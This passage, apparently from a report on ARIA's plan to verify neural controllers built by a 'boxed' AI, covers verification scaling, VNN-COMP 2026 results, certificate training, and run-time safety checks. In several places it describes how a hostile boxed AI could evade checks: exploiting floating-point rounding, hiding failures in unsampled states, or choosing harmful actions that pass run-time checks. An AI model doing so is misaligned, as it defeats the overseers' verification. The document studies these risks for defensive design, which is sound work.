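Each additional state variable multiplies the work. With 100 cells per axis, two dimensions need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion. A computer that checks a million cells per second would take about 12 days to check six dimensions and about three million years to check ten. The simulated power grid of Zetto and colleagues has 20 lines, and a model that recorded only the flow on each line would need 10^40 cells. Random disturbances add more work, because the verifier must also bound an average over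 all possible disturbances at each cell.

L is also hard to find for a neural network. The usual shortcut is to multiply together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. For the absolute-value network f, each of the two layers can stretch a distance by up to √2, which gives a bound of 2, although the true constant is 1. Ten copies of f in a row still compute the absolute value of x, but the bound grows to 1,024. The cells would then have to be about a thousand times narrower than necessary, which means a million times as many cells in two dimensions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) also criticizes Lipschitz bounds for language models as too loose. There is no general way to do much better, since Froese and colleagues show that even approximating the constant is NP-hard for networks of three or more layers.

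Branch and bound works as an adaptive grid that needs no Lipschitz constant, because it computes new linear bounds for each box. In one set of 12 test problems from 2026, verifiers had to check safety certificates over the whole state space of control systems with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems with about 90 seconds for each, whereas a fixed grid might have needed a trillion cells for the largest. The networks were small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), and branch and bound still slows down steeply as dimensions are added.

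### Closed loops

Another way to prove safety is to track the set of all possible states forward, step by step, and show that it never includes an unsafe state. The verifier then has to bound the controller's output at every step, and the error in each bound carries over into the next.

In the room without draughts, x' = x + u and u = -0.5x. If x lies between -1 and 1, then u lies between -0.5 and 0.5. Adding these intervals puts x' between -1.5 and 1.5, but the true range is -0.5 to 0.5. The bound is too wide because the addition ignores the fact that heating responds to temperature. The interval grows by half at every step, so after ten steps the bound on the deviation is about 58 degrees, even though the controller is stable and the true maximum is about a thousandth of a degree.

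Modern tools keep track of how x and u are related by describing the set of states with formulas in the starting state, so that x and u can partly cancel. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 closed loops with neural controllers. In one loop, a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units steers a simple model of a car for 10 seconds. It chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds, so the tool must pass the set of states through the network 50 times. The starting positions cover a square only 0.05 units wide. The tool would have to divide a larger starting set into many small ones, each with its own proof.

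Each choice of action further multiplies the cases a verification tool must check. In a test with two aircraft, a pilot can choose any of three accelerations each second while the collision-avoidance system reports no conflict. Ten such seconds allow 59,049 sequences of accelerations, though many lead to similar states that the tool can merge.

The certificates in the last section avoid accumulating errors because their conditions concern a single step. But the verifier has to check those conditions at every state where they apply, including many that the system would never visit.

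### Cameras

So far the controller's inputs have been quantities in the environment model, such as temperature and speed, but a camera image is not part of that model. The model may record that an aircraft is two metres left of the centre line, but no simple formula converts that position into the brightness of each pixel, which also depends on the weather, the time of day and the dirt on the lens.

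Many verification problems define the allowed inputs by starting from a photograph and letting each pixel change slightly. The resulting set of images is precise, but it doesn't correspond to what the aircraft will encounter. Moving the camera by a few centimetres may change many pixels by more than this allows, while adding faint noise to every pixel stays within the set.

A more faithful method computes how the image changes as the camera moves through a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room. So far it can cover only tiny camera movements, around a hundredth of a millimetre in test problems of this type.

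The other option is to replace the camera with a second neural network. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, researchers trained a network to generate images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. They then joined this generator to the controller. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine of the verifiers tested in 2026 solved all 60 verification problems about it. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never learned to draw it. Under ARIA's plan, the generator would be part of the environment model, and the experts would have to audit a network that they can't read.

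### The 2026 competition

The test problems mentioned so far, apart from the closed loops of Sasaki and colleagues, come from an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which 13 verifiers ran on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. Whoever proposed a set of problems chose its time limits, usually so that the whole set took at most six hours.

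The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. That percentage flatters the field somewhat, because 1,080 of the problems concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Without them, the figure is 91%. These are some of the winner's results, with the average time allowed per problem:

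| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Time allowed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Power flow in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
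| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner handled a classifier with 138 million parameters but failed on many vision transformers with about 70,000. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply their internal signals together, which loosens the bounds. Difficulty also depends on what has to be proved. The questions about the large classifier concern small changes to individual pictures, whereas a safety certificate has to hold over a whole state space. The largest networks in the table that a verifier has checked over a whole state space have about 4,000 parameters.

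The power-flow problems are the closest to ARIA's example. Each network predicts how a grid should run for a given demand, and the verifier bounds how far the prediction can break the limits on lines, generators and voltages. This is encouraging for grid controllers, but each problem concerns one prediction at a time, so verifying them does not show that a grid stays safe over weeks of switching.

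Today's large language models are far outside this range. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified bounds inside GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but only for the attention scores of its first two layers, near a handful of sample texts. There are also too many possible text inputs to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all.

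ARIA's boxed AI would not have to be small enough to verify, because a verifier would only have to check the controller and its certificate. But the controllers would have to be small networks, or large ones with simple specifications.

### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. A program that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, but it gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. Even a correct proof about exact arithmetic can therefore fail to hold for the deployed controller, whose output may depend on the order in which its chip adds numbers.

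Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can be exploited systematically. They found inputs on which a trained network failed even though a complete verifier had declared it robust. They also designed a network that another verifier wrongly assessed. Such failures may be rare by accident, but a hostile boxed AI could deliberately build a controller that exploits these errors. The defence is to round every bound in the cautious direction and to fix in advance how the deployed controller does its arithmetic, though this makes the bounds slightly looser and the verifier slower.

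Rounding also made the competition hard to judge. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges could count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input of every counterexample to satisfy the specification exactly. Eight verifiers still gave answers that the organisers recorded as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. One new verifier had the most, 955, mainly because of a late bug, but an established verifier had 94 and the winner had one.

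Some wrong proofs may have gone undetected. A program called ACT claimed to have verified all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples from that set, so a false claim would probably go unnoticed.

### Verifiers that output proofs

A modern verifier is a large program tuned for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes proving it correct as generally infeasible. The alternative is to have the verifier output a proof that a small checker can confirm, so that the verifier itself doesn't have to be trusted. ARIA chose the same approach for the boxed AI.

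*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how a verifier called Marabou produces proofs. Each proof is a tree that records every split into cases. At the end of each branch, it lists contradictory inequalities and the multiple of each to add to show the contradiction. For the claim that f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) never exceeds 1 when x is between -1 and 1, the tree has two branches. In the branch where x ≥ 0, the output equals x. Adding the input bound x ≤ 1 to the supposed violation x > 1 gives 1 > 1, which is impossible. The other branch works the same way with -x. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover all cases and that the sums are correct.

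The first checker for Marabou's proofs was an ordinary C++ program that could make rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in a language that let them prove both the checker and the mathematics behind it correct. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach with Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export, but work to bring the full branch-and-bound search into Lean was still under way.

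These proofs can be enormous because the proof tree repeats the verifier's whole search. If the verifier needed a billion boxes, the checker has to confirm a billion branches. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies ways to shrink them. ARIA's plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find, which is only partly true for neural networks. A counterexample is always short, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. But if every safe network had a short proof of safety, NP would equal coNP. Whether it does is an open question in computer science, and most experts expect the answer to be no.

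The competition does not yet require proofs, which Ladner and colleagues list as a longer-term goal, so most of its results rest on trust in the verifiers. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. It solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error, but few people would want to approve a grid controller based only on such a program's output. The tools for the probabilistic guarantees that ARIA wants are further behind. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that the newer verifiers that produce such guarantees still lack checkable proofs.

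## Training a controller so that it can be verified

Training a controller for reward and then searching for a certificate often fails. The controller may be unsafe, because rare failures hardly change the average reward that training optimizes. Or it may be safe but have no certificate that the search can find.

The heated room shows how the second problem arises. As before, it starts up to 2 degrees off target and has to get within half a degree without ever being 6 degrees off, which would damage equipment. Suppose a trained controller corrects half of any deviation up to 3 degrees. Larger deviations were rare in training, and its correction shrinks to zero at 4 degrees. For practical purposes the controller is safe, since the small draughts in the model will almost never push the room from 2 degrees off to 3. But the certificate V = x²/4 has to fall on average at every state between the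 goal and 6 degrees. At 4 degrees the controller makes no correction, so the expected value of V rises from 4 to (16 + 0.01)/4 = 4.0025, and a verifier would reject the certificate.

Engineers could fix either the controller or the certificate. If they retrain the controller to respond properly to large deviations, the old certificate works. Or they could keep the controller and use the certificate V = (x/2)⁶, which is at most 1 at the start and reaches 11.4 at 3 degrees. If we set β to 11.4, V only has to fall between the goal and 3 degrees, and it falls as required throughout that range. The chance of damage before the room reaches its goal is therefore at most 1/11.4, or about 9%.

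When both parts are neural networks, nobody can work out how to repair them by inspection. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) notes that neural controllers often fail to achieve high success probabilities, and that developers then retrain them repeatedly without clear guidance about what to change.

### The learner-verifier loop

A failed proof does provide some guidance, because it often identifies a state at which a condition fails. The learner-verifier loop uses these states as training data. Žikelić and colleagues used such a loop in their 2022 work on reach-avoid supermartingales, and *VeRecycle* (2025) calls this kind of search the state of the art for probabilistic reach-avoid certificates. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, run it as follows:

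1. An ordinary reinforcement learning program trains a first controller, with no guarantee.
2. A program called the learner trains a second network as the certificate. It samples states, computes how badly each one violates the certificate's conditions, and adjusts both networks to reduce the violations.
3. The verifier divides the state space into cells and checks, with sound bounds, that the conditions hold throughout each cell.
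4. If every cell passes, the loop stops.
5. If a cell fails, the verifier tests the conditions at the cell's centre. If they hold there, the bound may simply have been too loose, so the verifier splits the cell and checks the smaller ones. If they fail there, the certificate is wrong.
6. Once the verifier has found a state where the certificate is wrong, it sends the failing points to the learner as counterexamples. The learner adds them to its training data and returns to step 2.

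If the loop stops at step 4 and the proof rule and the verifier are correct, the controller meets its specification in the environment model. In ARIA's scheme, the boxed AI could run the whole loop thousands of times with its own copy of the verifier and submit only the finished pair to the checker.

The loop proves nothing while it is still running. A counterexample shows that the certificate is wrong, but not that the controller is unsafe, as in the example of the room at 4 degrees. The learner can also bring back an older counterexample when it fixes a new one. This is more likely in Badings and colleagues' program because it stores a limited number of counterexamples and replaces some at random in each round. If time runs out before the loop produces a proof, the operators do not know whether the controller is unsafe, the certificate network is too small or the training was unlucky.

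Researchers have also built the loop with other verifiers. Abate describes a version that checks the conditions with a logic solver instead of a grid of cells. Kong and colleagues warn that such solvers slow down as the number of state variables grows. They also warn that some solvers allow a small numerical tolerance and so return false counterexamples, which require extra rounds of training.

Abate also distinguishes two kinds of certificate. One kind shows only that a suitable action exists at every state, so the machine has to solve an optimisation problem during operation to find it. The other covers one fixed controller, which the loop trains together with the certificate. This second kind suits ARIA's scheme better, because the checker can examine the exact controller that leaves the box.

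### Steep certificates

A specification that requires success with probability 99.9999% makes the verifier's work much harder. The certificate then has to climb from at most 1 at the start to 1,000,000 at unsafe states. In the room these are 4 degrees apart, so the average climb is 250,000 per degree. Steep functions need small cells, because the expected fall at each cell's centre has to exceed a margin of τK, where τ is the size of the cell and

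K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the environment model and the controller.

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. This has to climb only from 0 to ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, which is about 3.5 per degree in the room. If U is the logarithm, the condition on each step becomes

log E[exp(U(x'))] ≤ U(x) - ε,

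which means that the original certificate has to fall by a fixed fraction. The margin also becomes a fraction of the certificate's current value, whereas the old margin had to allow for the steepest slope anywhere. In their example for a 99.99% specification, the cells can be more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. With two state variables, that means at least 3,600 times fewer cells.

Their second improvement gives tighter Lipschitz constants than the usual product over the layers. Badings and colleagues weight each unit by how strongly the next layer responds to it, and they also use the fact that a ReLU is the average of x and |x|. One of their examples is the network

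f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(4x₁ - x₂) + 2 ReLU(x₂ - x₁).

If we measure distance by adding up the changes in the two inputs, the usual method gives a constant of 10. The weights reduce it to 6, and the two ideas together reduce it to 4, which is the exact value. The calculation takes a fraction of a second, which matters because a typical run calls the verifier 3 to 10 times.

They compared this with their own implementation of the earlier method on four systems with two state variables each. Both the controller and the certificate had three hidden layers of 128 units, or about 34,000 parameters. They repeated every experiment ten times and counted it as a failure if three or more runs took longer than 30 minutes. The table gives the highest probability that each method certified, with the average time:

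| System | Earlier method | Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% in 699 seconds | 99.9999% in 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | Failed at 80%, the lowest tried | 99.9999% in 175 seconds |
| Pendulum | 80% in 721 seconds | 99.9999% in 137 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 80% in 252 seconds | 99.9999% in 137 seconds |

This is a large gain because, on these systems, a very strict specification is now only slightly harder to certify than a lax one. The main remaining obstacle is the number of state variables rather than the steepness of the certificate. Of two systems with three variables, the method certified one at 99.9999% in under 8 minutes and the other only up to 99.99%. In preliminary tests on a system with four variables, it certified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

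The team also started the loop from controllers trained by four other reinforcement learning algorithms for between 10,000 and a million steps. The loop usually succeeded whichever algorithm had trained the controller. Longer training for reward tended to make certification slightly slower. No single choice of settings worked for every controller. One choice failed on several pendulum controllers, while another certified all the pendulum controllers but failed on some of the longest-trained controllers for two other systems.

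The learner changes the controller as it learns, so the certified controller is not the one produced by optimizing the reward. The main results are probabilities and computing times, which do not show how much those changes reduce the reward.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Step 2 of the loop penalises violations at sampled states. Even if the penalty were zero, a developer who skipped the verifier would not know whether the conditions hold at the states between the samples. Kong and colleagues trained certificates with penalties for six systems and then tested the conditions on a large random sample of states. All six certificates violated a condition at one or more of those states.

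Their main method moves the verifier's bounds into the training itself. They work with stochastic differential equations, so the certificate's average rate of change has to be negative where the earlier conditions required a fall in each step. For the room in continuous time, dx = u dt + 0.1 dB, take the controller u = -kx and the certificate V = x²/4. The average rate of change of V is

0.0025 - kx²/2.

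Between 0.5 and 1 degree, x² is at least 0.25, so the rate is at most 0.0025 - 0.125k throughout that cell. If we require it to be at most -0.01, the cell contributes

max(0, 0.0125 - 0.125k)

to the training loss. At k = 0.05 this is 0.00625, and training lowers it by increasing k until k reaches 0.1 and the contribution is zero. At that point the condition holds for every temperature in the cell, including those that no sample would have hit. The full loss adds up such terms over all cells and all conditions. When it reaches zero, the certificate is valid and no separate verification is needed, apart from the independent check that ARIA's scheme would require anyway.

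Kong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a certificate satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss goes to zero as the cells shrink. But training is not guaranteed to find such a certificate. The program returns "UNSAT" when it reaches its computing limit, although in logic "UNSAT" means that no solution exists.

To keep the number of cells manageable, the program regularly splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbours that pass by a wide margin. It needs far fewer cells than a 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues that trains first and verifies afterwards. It was slower on a pendulum with a given controller, taking 423 seconds against 129, but it did better with three state variables. On one type of system, the older method ran out of memory after 434,186 cells, while the new one certified a 95% success probability with 7,319 cells in under 11 minutes.

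On the same type of system, the new method took 14 seconds with two variables and almost 32 hours with five. Each additional variable multiplied the time by about 20 on average. If the time kept growing at this rate, seven variables would take about a year and a half.

The method can also train a controller together with its certificate, and it did so for four systems. In each case the required success probability was 95%, and the certificate network had two hidden layers of 64 units.

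| System | State variables | Controller | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with limited torque | 2 | 8 hidden units | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Linear system with noise that grows with the state | 2 | 16 hidden units | 1,681 | 6 minutes |
| Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos | 3 | No hidden units | 68,502 | 3.9 hours |
| XV-15 aircraft | 3 | 64 hidden units | 167,411 | 22.8 hours |

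The XV-15 is a NASA aircraft whose rotors tilt to take it from hovering to forward flight. The model tracks its speed, its flight path angle and the tilt of the rotors. The controller, which has only 451 parameters, sets the thrust, the angle of attack and the speed at which the rotors tilt. It has to bring the aircraft safely from near-hover to forward flight despite random disturbances.

All four controllers succeeded in every simulated run, so the 95% guarantee was conservative. But it is still weak, since it allows one failed transition in 20. Certifying 99.99% would need a much steeper certificate, and Kong and colleagues did not use logarithms.

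The only comparison with uncertified training also uses the aircraft. Kong and colleagues plot flights under the certified controller and under one trained on samples alone. The certified controller reached the goal with smoother control inputs, which suggests that the constraints did not make it worse at its task. But this is only one system, and the comparison is visual, with no figures for fuel, time or reward.

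### Samples in high dimensions

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a method without cells. They first train the networks with penalties and then adjust only the last layer of the certificate, so that the conditions hold at every one of N sampled states. Because the certificate depends linearly on its last layer, standard software can solve this problem exactly. If

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

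where d is the number of parameters in that layer, then with confidence 1 - δ the conditions fail on at most a fraction ε of states, weighted by how likely the sampling is to pick them. With d = 17, δ = one in a billion and ε = 0.001, this requires about 75,000 samples. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, and a system with ten variables took only 94 seconds with a million samples.

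The resulting certificate would prove a success probability above 99.999%, but only if its conditions also held on the states left over. Those could make up 0.013% of the sampling distribution. In ten dimensions, a box that covers 41% of each variable's range takes up about that fraction of the volume, because 0.41¹⁰ is about 0.00013. The leftover region could therefore be wide in every direction and lie on the system's path, and a hostile boxed AI might arrange for that. The method is useful for finding candidates on large systems, but it does not bound the probability of failure.

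### When a value function is a certificate

Many reinforcement learning programs already train a second network alongside the controller to estimate the value function, which gives the expected total discounted reward from each state if the controller stays as it is. Developers would save a lot of work if this function could also serve as the certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can under certain assumptions. ARIA partly funded the work.

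The simplest case is a system that stays in its goal for ever once it arrives. Let the reward be 1 for every step in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and let J(x) be the value of state x. In the goal, J is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 - γ) and is the highest value possible. Outside the goal the immediate reward is 0, so

J(x) = γ E[J(x')].

The expected value after one step is therefore J(x)/γ, which is higher than J(x) because γ is less than 1. It follows that the function

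W(x) = 1/(1 - γ) - J(x)

is never negative and is expected to fall at every step until the system reaches its goal. This is how a supermartingale certificate has to behave.

One of the paper's examples is almost the same as the heated room. The closed loop is x' = 0.5x + w, where w is a draught of at most 0.1. The state starts at 100 and has to settle between -1 and 1 without first dropping below -1, which always takes seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the value is 100 in the goal and 100 × 0.99⁷ = 93.2 at the start. W therefore starts at 100 − 93.2 = 6.8, falls to 5.9 after one step, and is 0 when the state reaches the goal.

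The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The system starts in a known set of states and never leaves it.
- From every state in that set, the controller meets the specification with probability 1.
- The average time to reach the rewarded states has an upper limit H. This ensures that W falls by at least (1 - γ)γ^(H - 1) per step, so that the fall can't shrink to nothing.
- The reward has the right form, and the value function is exact.

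The theorem also covers specifications about endless operation, such as visiting two places repeatedly while avoiding a third. For some of these, the reward depends on which states the controller will never leave, which Abate and colleagues say is generally unrealistic to compute. They therefore offer a second reward that depends only on the specification. It gives a bonus for the required visits and a penalty for each step spent waiting for one, and it discounts only the steps that have a bonus or penalty. The bonus has to be large enough relative to the penalty. For example, it must be at least 8.4 times the penalty if γ is 0.99 and the average number of penalised steps before a required visit is at most 7. How well ordinary learning algorithms would work with this unusual discounting is an open question.

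The experiments use a maze of 20 by 20 squares, in which a move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and slips to one side the rest of the time. For each of eight specifications, Abate and colleagues took one controller that always meets it and one that doesn't. They calculated the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. With both kinds of reward, all eight good controllers produced valid certificates and all eight bad ones failed the check. A separate model checker confirmed the results. The experiments involved no neural networks or continuous states, so they test the theorem but not the use that would make it valuable. The method leaves the controller unchanged, so it doesn't reduce its performance.

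A learned value function would contain errors, but the verifier can still check the certificate's conditions directly. If the conditions hold, the certificate is valid even if nobody can confirm the theorem's assumptions. If they fail, the developer has to find where the value function is wrong, and Abate and colleagues do not yet know how best to correct it.

The requirement of probability 1 is a more basic limit, since ARIA's specifications allow a small chance of failure. The rule for a function h in the section on certificates suggests a way to avoid this limit. Suppose a run ends with a reward of 1 when the system reaches its goal and a reward of 0 when it reaches an unsafe state. The value function then satisfies h(x) = γ E[h(x')] in every other state, which is the rule's condition with λ = γ, so its value at the starting state is a lower bound on the probability of success.

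Discounting makes this bound too low. The room needs two or three steps from 2 degrees, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is at most about 0.98, however reliable the controller is. Certifying 99.99% over three steps would require a γ of at least 0.99997. Rewards tens of thousands of steps away would then still count, which usually makes a value function harder to learn.

### Gentler and smaller controllers

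Developers can also make a controller easier to verify by limiting how much its output changes between nearby states. The margin in the grid check is proportional to L_π + 1, where L_π is the controller's Lipschitz constant. Reducing L_π from 9 to 1 therefore allows cells five times as wide, so a two-dimensional grid needs only 1/25 as many. Badings and colleagues penalised large Lipschitz constants when they trained the starting controllers for their main experiments.

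Too strict a limit on the controller's Lipschitz constant harms performance. In the room example, u = -kx has Lipschitz constant k, and lowering k from 0.5 to 0.1 would double the temperature's long-run standard deviation, from 0.115 to 0.23 degrees. For an unstable system, the limit can make stabilization impossible. If x' = 2x + u + w, the deviation doubles at each step without control, and no controller with a Lipschitz constant below 1 can stop it from growing.

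ARIA's first thesis proposed another route, which is to shrink a frontier model until it is small enough to verify. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the outputs of a large one, while pruning removes weights that contribute little. If the large model had a certificate with some slack, that certificate could also hold for the small one. For instance, the proof for the room with u = -0.5x and V = x²/4 still works if a copy's output differs from the controller's by up to 0.2 degrees of heating at every state. But distillation usually minimises the average error over samples, which permits a large error at a rare state, so somebody would still have to verify the copy. Frontier models are also far too large to certify, so there would be no certificate to carry over.

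Distillation would therefore supply only the starting controller for the learner-verifier loop. Badings and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, because the loop usually worked with starting controllers from different sources. But every controller they used, like those of Kong and colleagues, was a small network trained directly for a simple task. None of these experiments shows that a network small enough to verify can keep the abilities that would make a frontier model worth distilling. To show that, researchers would have to distil a frontier model into a controller for a system that direct training can't handle, certify the controller, and measure how much performance it lost.

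## Run-time checks and backup controllers

A controller that is too large to certify may still be usable if a trusted program checks each action before it takes effect. Run-time verification covers only the current state and the proposed action, whereas verification before deployment has to cover every state the controller might meet. If the check fails or runs out of time, a backup controller takes over. ARIA notes that run-time verification is particularly useful when a proof in advance would require exponentially many cases.

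### The simplex architecture

In the simplex architecture, an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, and a decision module hands control to a simpler, proven backup controller whenever the advanced one might cause a safety violation. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the architecture as about 20 years old. The module can't just check that the next state is safe, because a vehicle may be clear of an obstacle and still be moving too fast to stop.

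In the original design, engineers had to prove the backup controller safe in advance, which is difficult for most nonlinear systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. Their decision module always stores a backup plan, which is a list of commands. A plan is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows. Each step runs as follows:

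1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller adds further commands, which makes a plan that begins with this action.
3. The decision module checks whether the new plan is permanently safe. If it is, it replaces the stored plan. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

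The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan. After it carries out the first command of such a plan, the rest of the plan is also permanently safe, and the module replaces a plan only with another permanently safe one. So the system has a safe plan at every step and never leaves its limits. The proof assumes nothing about either controller, so it holds even if both are faulty or hostile.

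Take a vehicle that moves at 10 m/s, has 12 m to a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 m here, so "brake until stationary" is a permanently safe plan. The advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. The vehicle would travel

10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

and reach 10.2 m/s. It would then need 10.40 m to stop and have 10.99 m left, so the module allows the action.

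If the controller proposed the same action again, the vehicle would travel another 1.03 m, reach 10.4 m/s and then need 10.82 m to stop. That makes 11.85 m in total, but only 10.99 m is left, so the module would reject the action and the vehicle would brake, stopping 0.59 m short of the obstacle. Even holding its speed for another 0.1 seconds would fail the check, because that needs 11.42 m.

The result depends on the model of the brakes. If the engineers know only that braking on a wet road gives a deceleration between 4.5 and 5 m/s², the check has to use 4.5 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s then takes up to 11.11 m, so the starting position is still safe. But the module would reject even the first acceleration, because accelerating and then stopping could take 12.57 m.

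A decision module that rejected every proposal would also be safe, but it would be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if every action it proposes leaves some permanently safe plan, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the module always recognises the plan as permanently safe.

Run-time checks are attractive for ARIA's scheme because a boxed AI could supply a network of any size, and the proof would only have to cover the decision module. But the network can still choose any action that passes the check, so a hostile network would have many opportunities a day to cause a harm that the specification leaves out. The network also needs its own hardware, since it could otherwise crash the computer that runs the check.

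### Intervention and performance

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture on simulated F-16 aircraft that started on a circle and flew towards the opposite side, so that they would all meet in the middle. The backup controller used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With a decision module that required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. Fifteen aircraft, described by 240 state variables, came no closer to each other than 1,500.5 feet.

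The module also interfered less than the networks did. Under the networks alone, four aircraft stayed at least 5,342 feet apart, much more than necessary. With the module, they came within 1,600 feet of each other and flew straighter courses.

These tests were run under favourable conditions, because the module simulated each plan without disturbances. The simulation may also be too slow. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. In the two seconds between decisions, the laptop could therefore simulate 15 aircraft for only about seven seconds of flight, whereas crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Without faster or parallel computation, a real system would keep running out of time and falling back on the stored plan. Simpler models can be checked much faster. For seven robots with linear dynamics, a check that covered every disturbance in a given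 range took about 2 milliseconds.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a rule that takes less computation. The rule predicts a safety-critical quantity one step ahead from its present value, speed and acceleration, and a linear backup controller takes over if the prediction passes a threshold. The threshold must be below the point where the backup controller would need more force than the motor can supply. In the heated room, if the heating can change the temperature by at most 1 degree per step, the backup rule u = -0.5x reaches that limit at a deviation of 2 degrees, so it must take over at a smaller deviation.

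These checks can be stricter than necessary. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them and attributes much of the excess caution to the fact that all three often test whether a backup manoeuvre is possible rather than whether the main controller would carry on safely. Suppose the obstacle in the braking example is a parked car and the main controller is about to steer around it. If braking is the only backup manoeuvre, the check stops the vehicle anyway. Engineers could add a swerve as another backup, but each additional manoeuvre takes time to check.

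Intervention doesn't always reduce performance. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a learned drone controller that a set of rules can override. On a hard mission, one of five tested, the drone succeeded in 7 of 36 flights without the rules and in 19 of 36 with them. Across all five missions, the drone with the rules succeeded in 94 of 180 flights, and the rules intervened about 6.7 times per flight. These counts don't prove a bound on the failure rate.

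A vehicle that avoids every collision can still take the wrong exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving software with faulty high-level commands and found that checks on the vehicle's immediate safety were not enough to keep it on its mission. Operators who want the run-time check to protect the mission as well have to include the mission's requirements in it.

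### Probabilistic shields

When equipment can fail at random, there may be no plan that is safe under every possible disturbance. A probabilistic shield blocks an action if its risk in the environment model is too high, and substitutes a safer one. Even if the shield limits the risk of each action separately, small risks add up over many actions, as do the errors of a method that checks each action statistically.

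*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the total risk of failure may not exceed 20%. At each of the first two stages, the controller chooses between a safe action and one that fails with probability 10%. The third and last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. Taking the risky action once brings the total risk to 19%, which is within the limit, but taking it twice brings the total to 27.1%. The shield should therefore allow the risky action at the second stage only if the controller chose the safe action at the first, and a rule that considers only the current state can't make that distinction.

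Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving the controller a risk budget, which starts at the total permitted risk. Before each action, the controller assigns a budget to every state that may follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, must not exceed the current budget. Each budget must also be at least the lowest risk any controller could achieve from its state.

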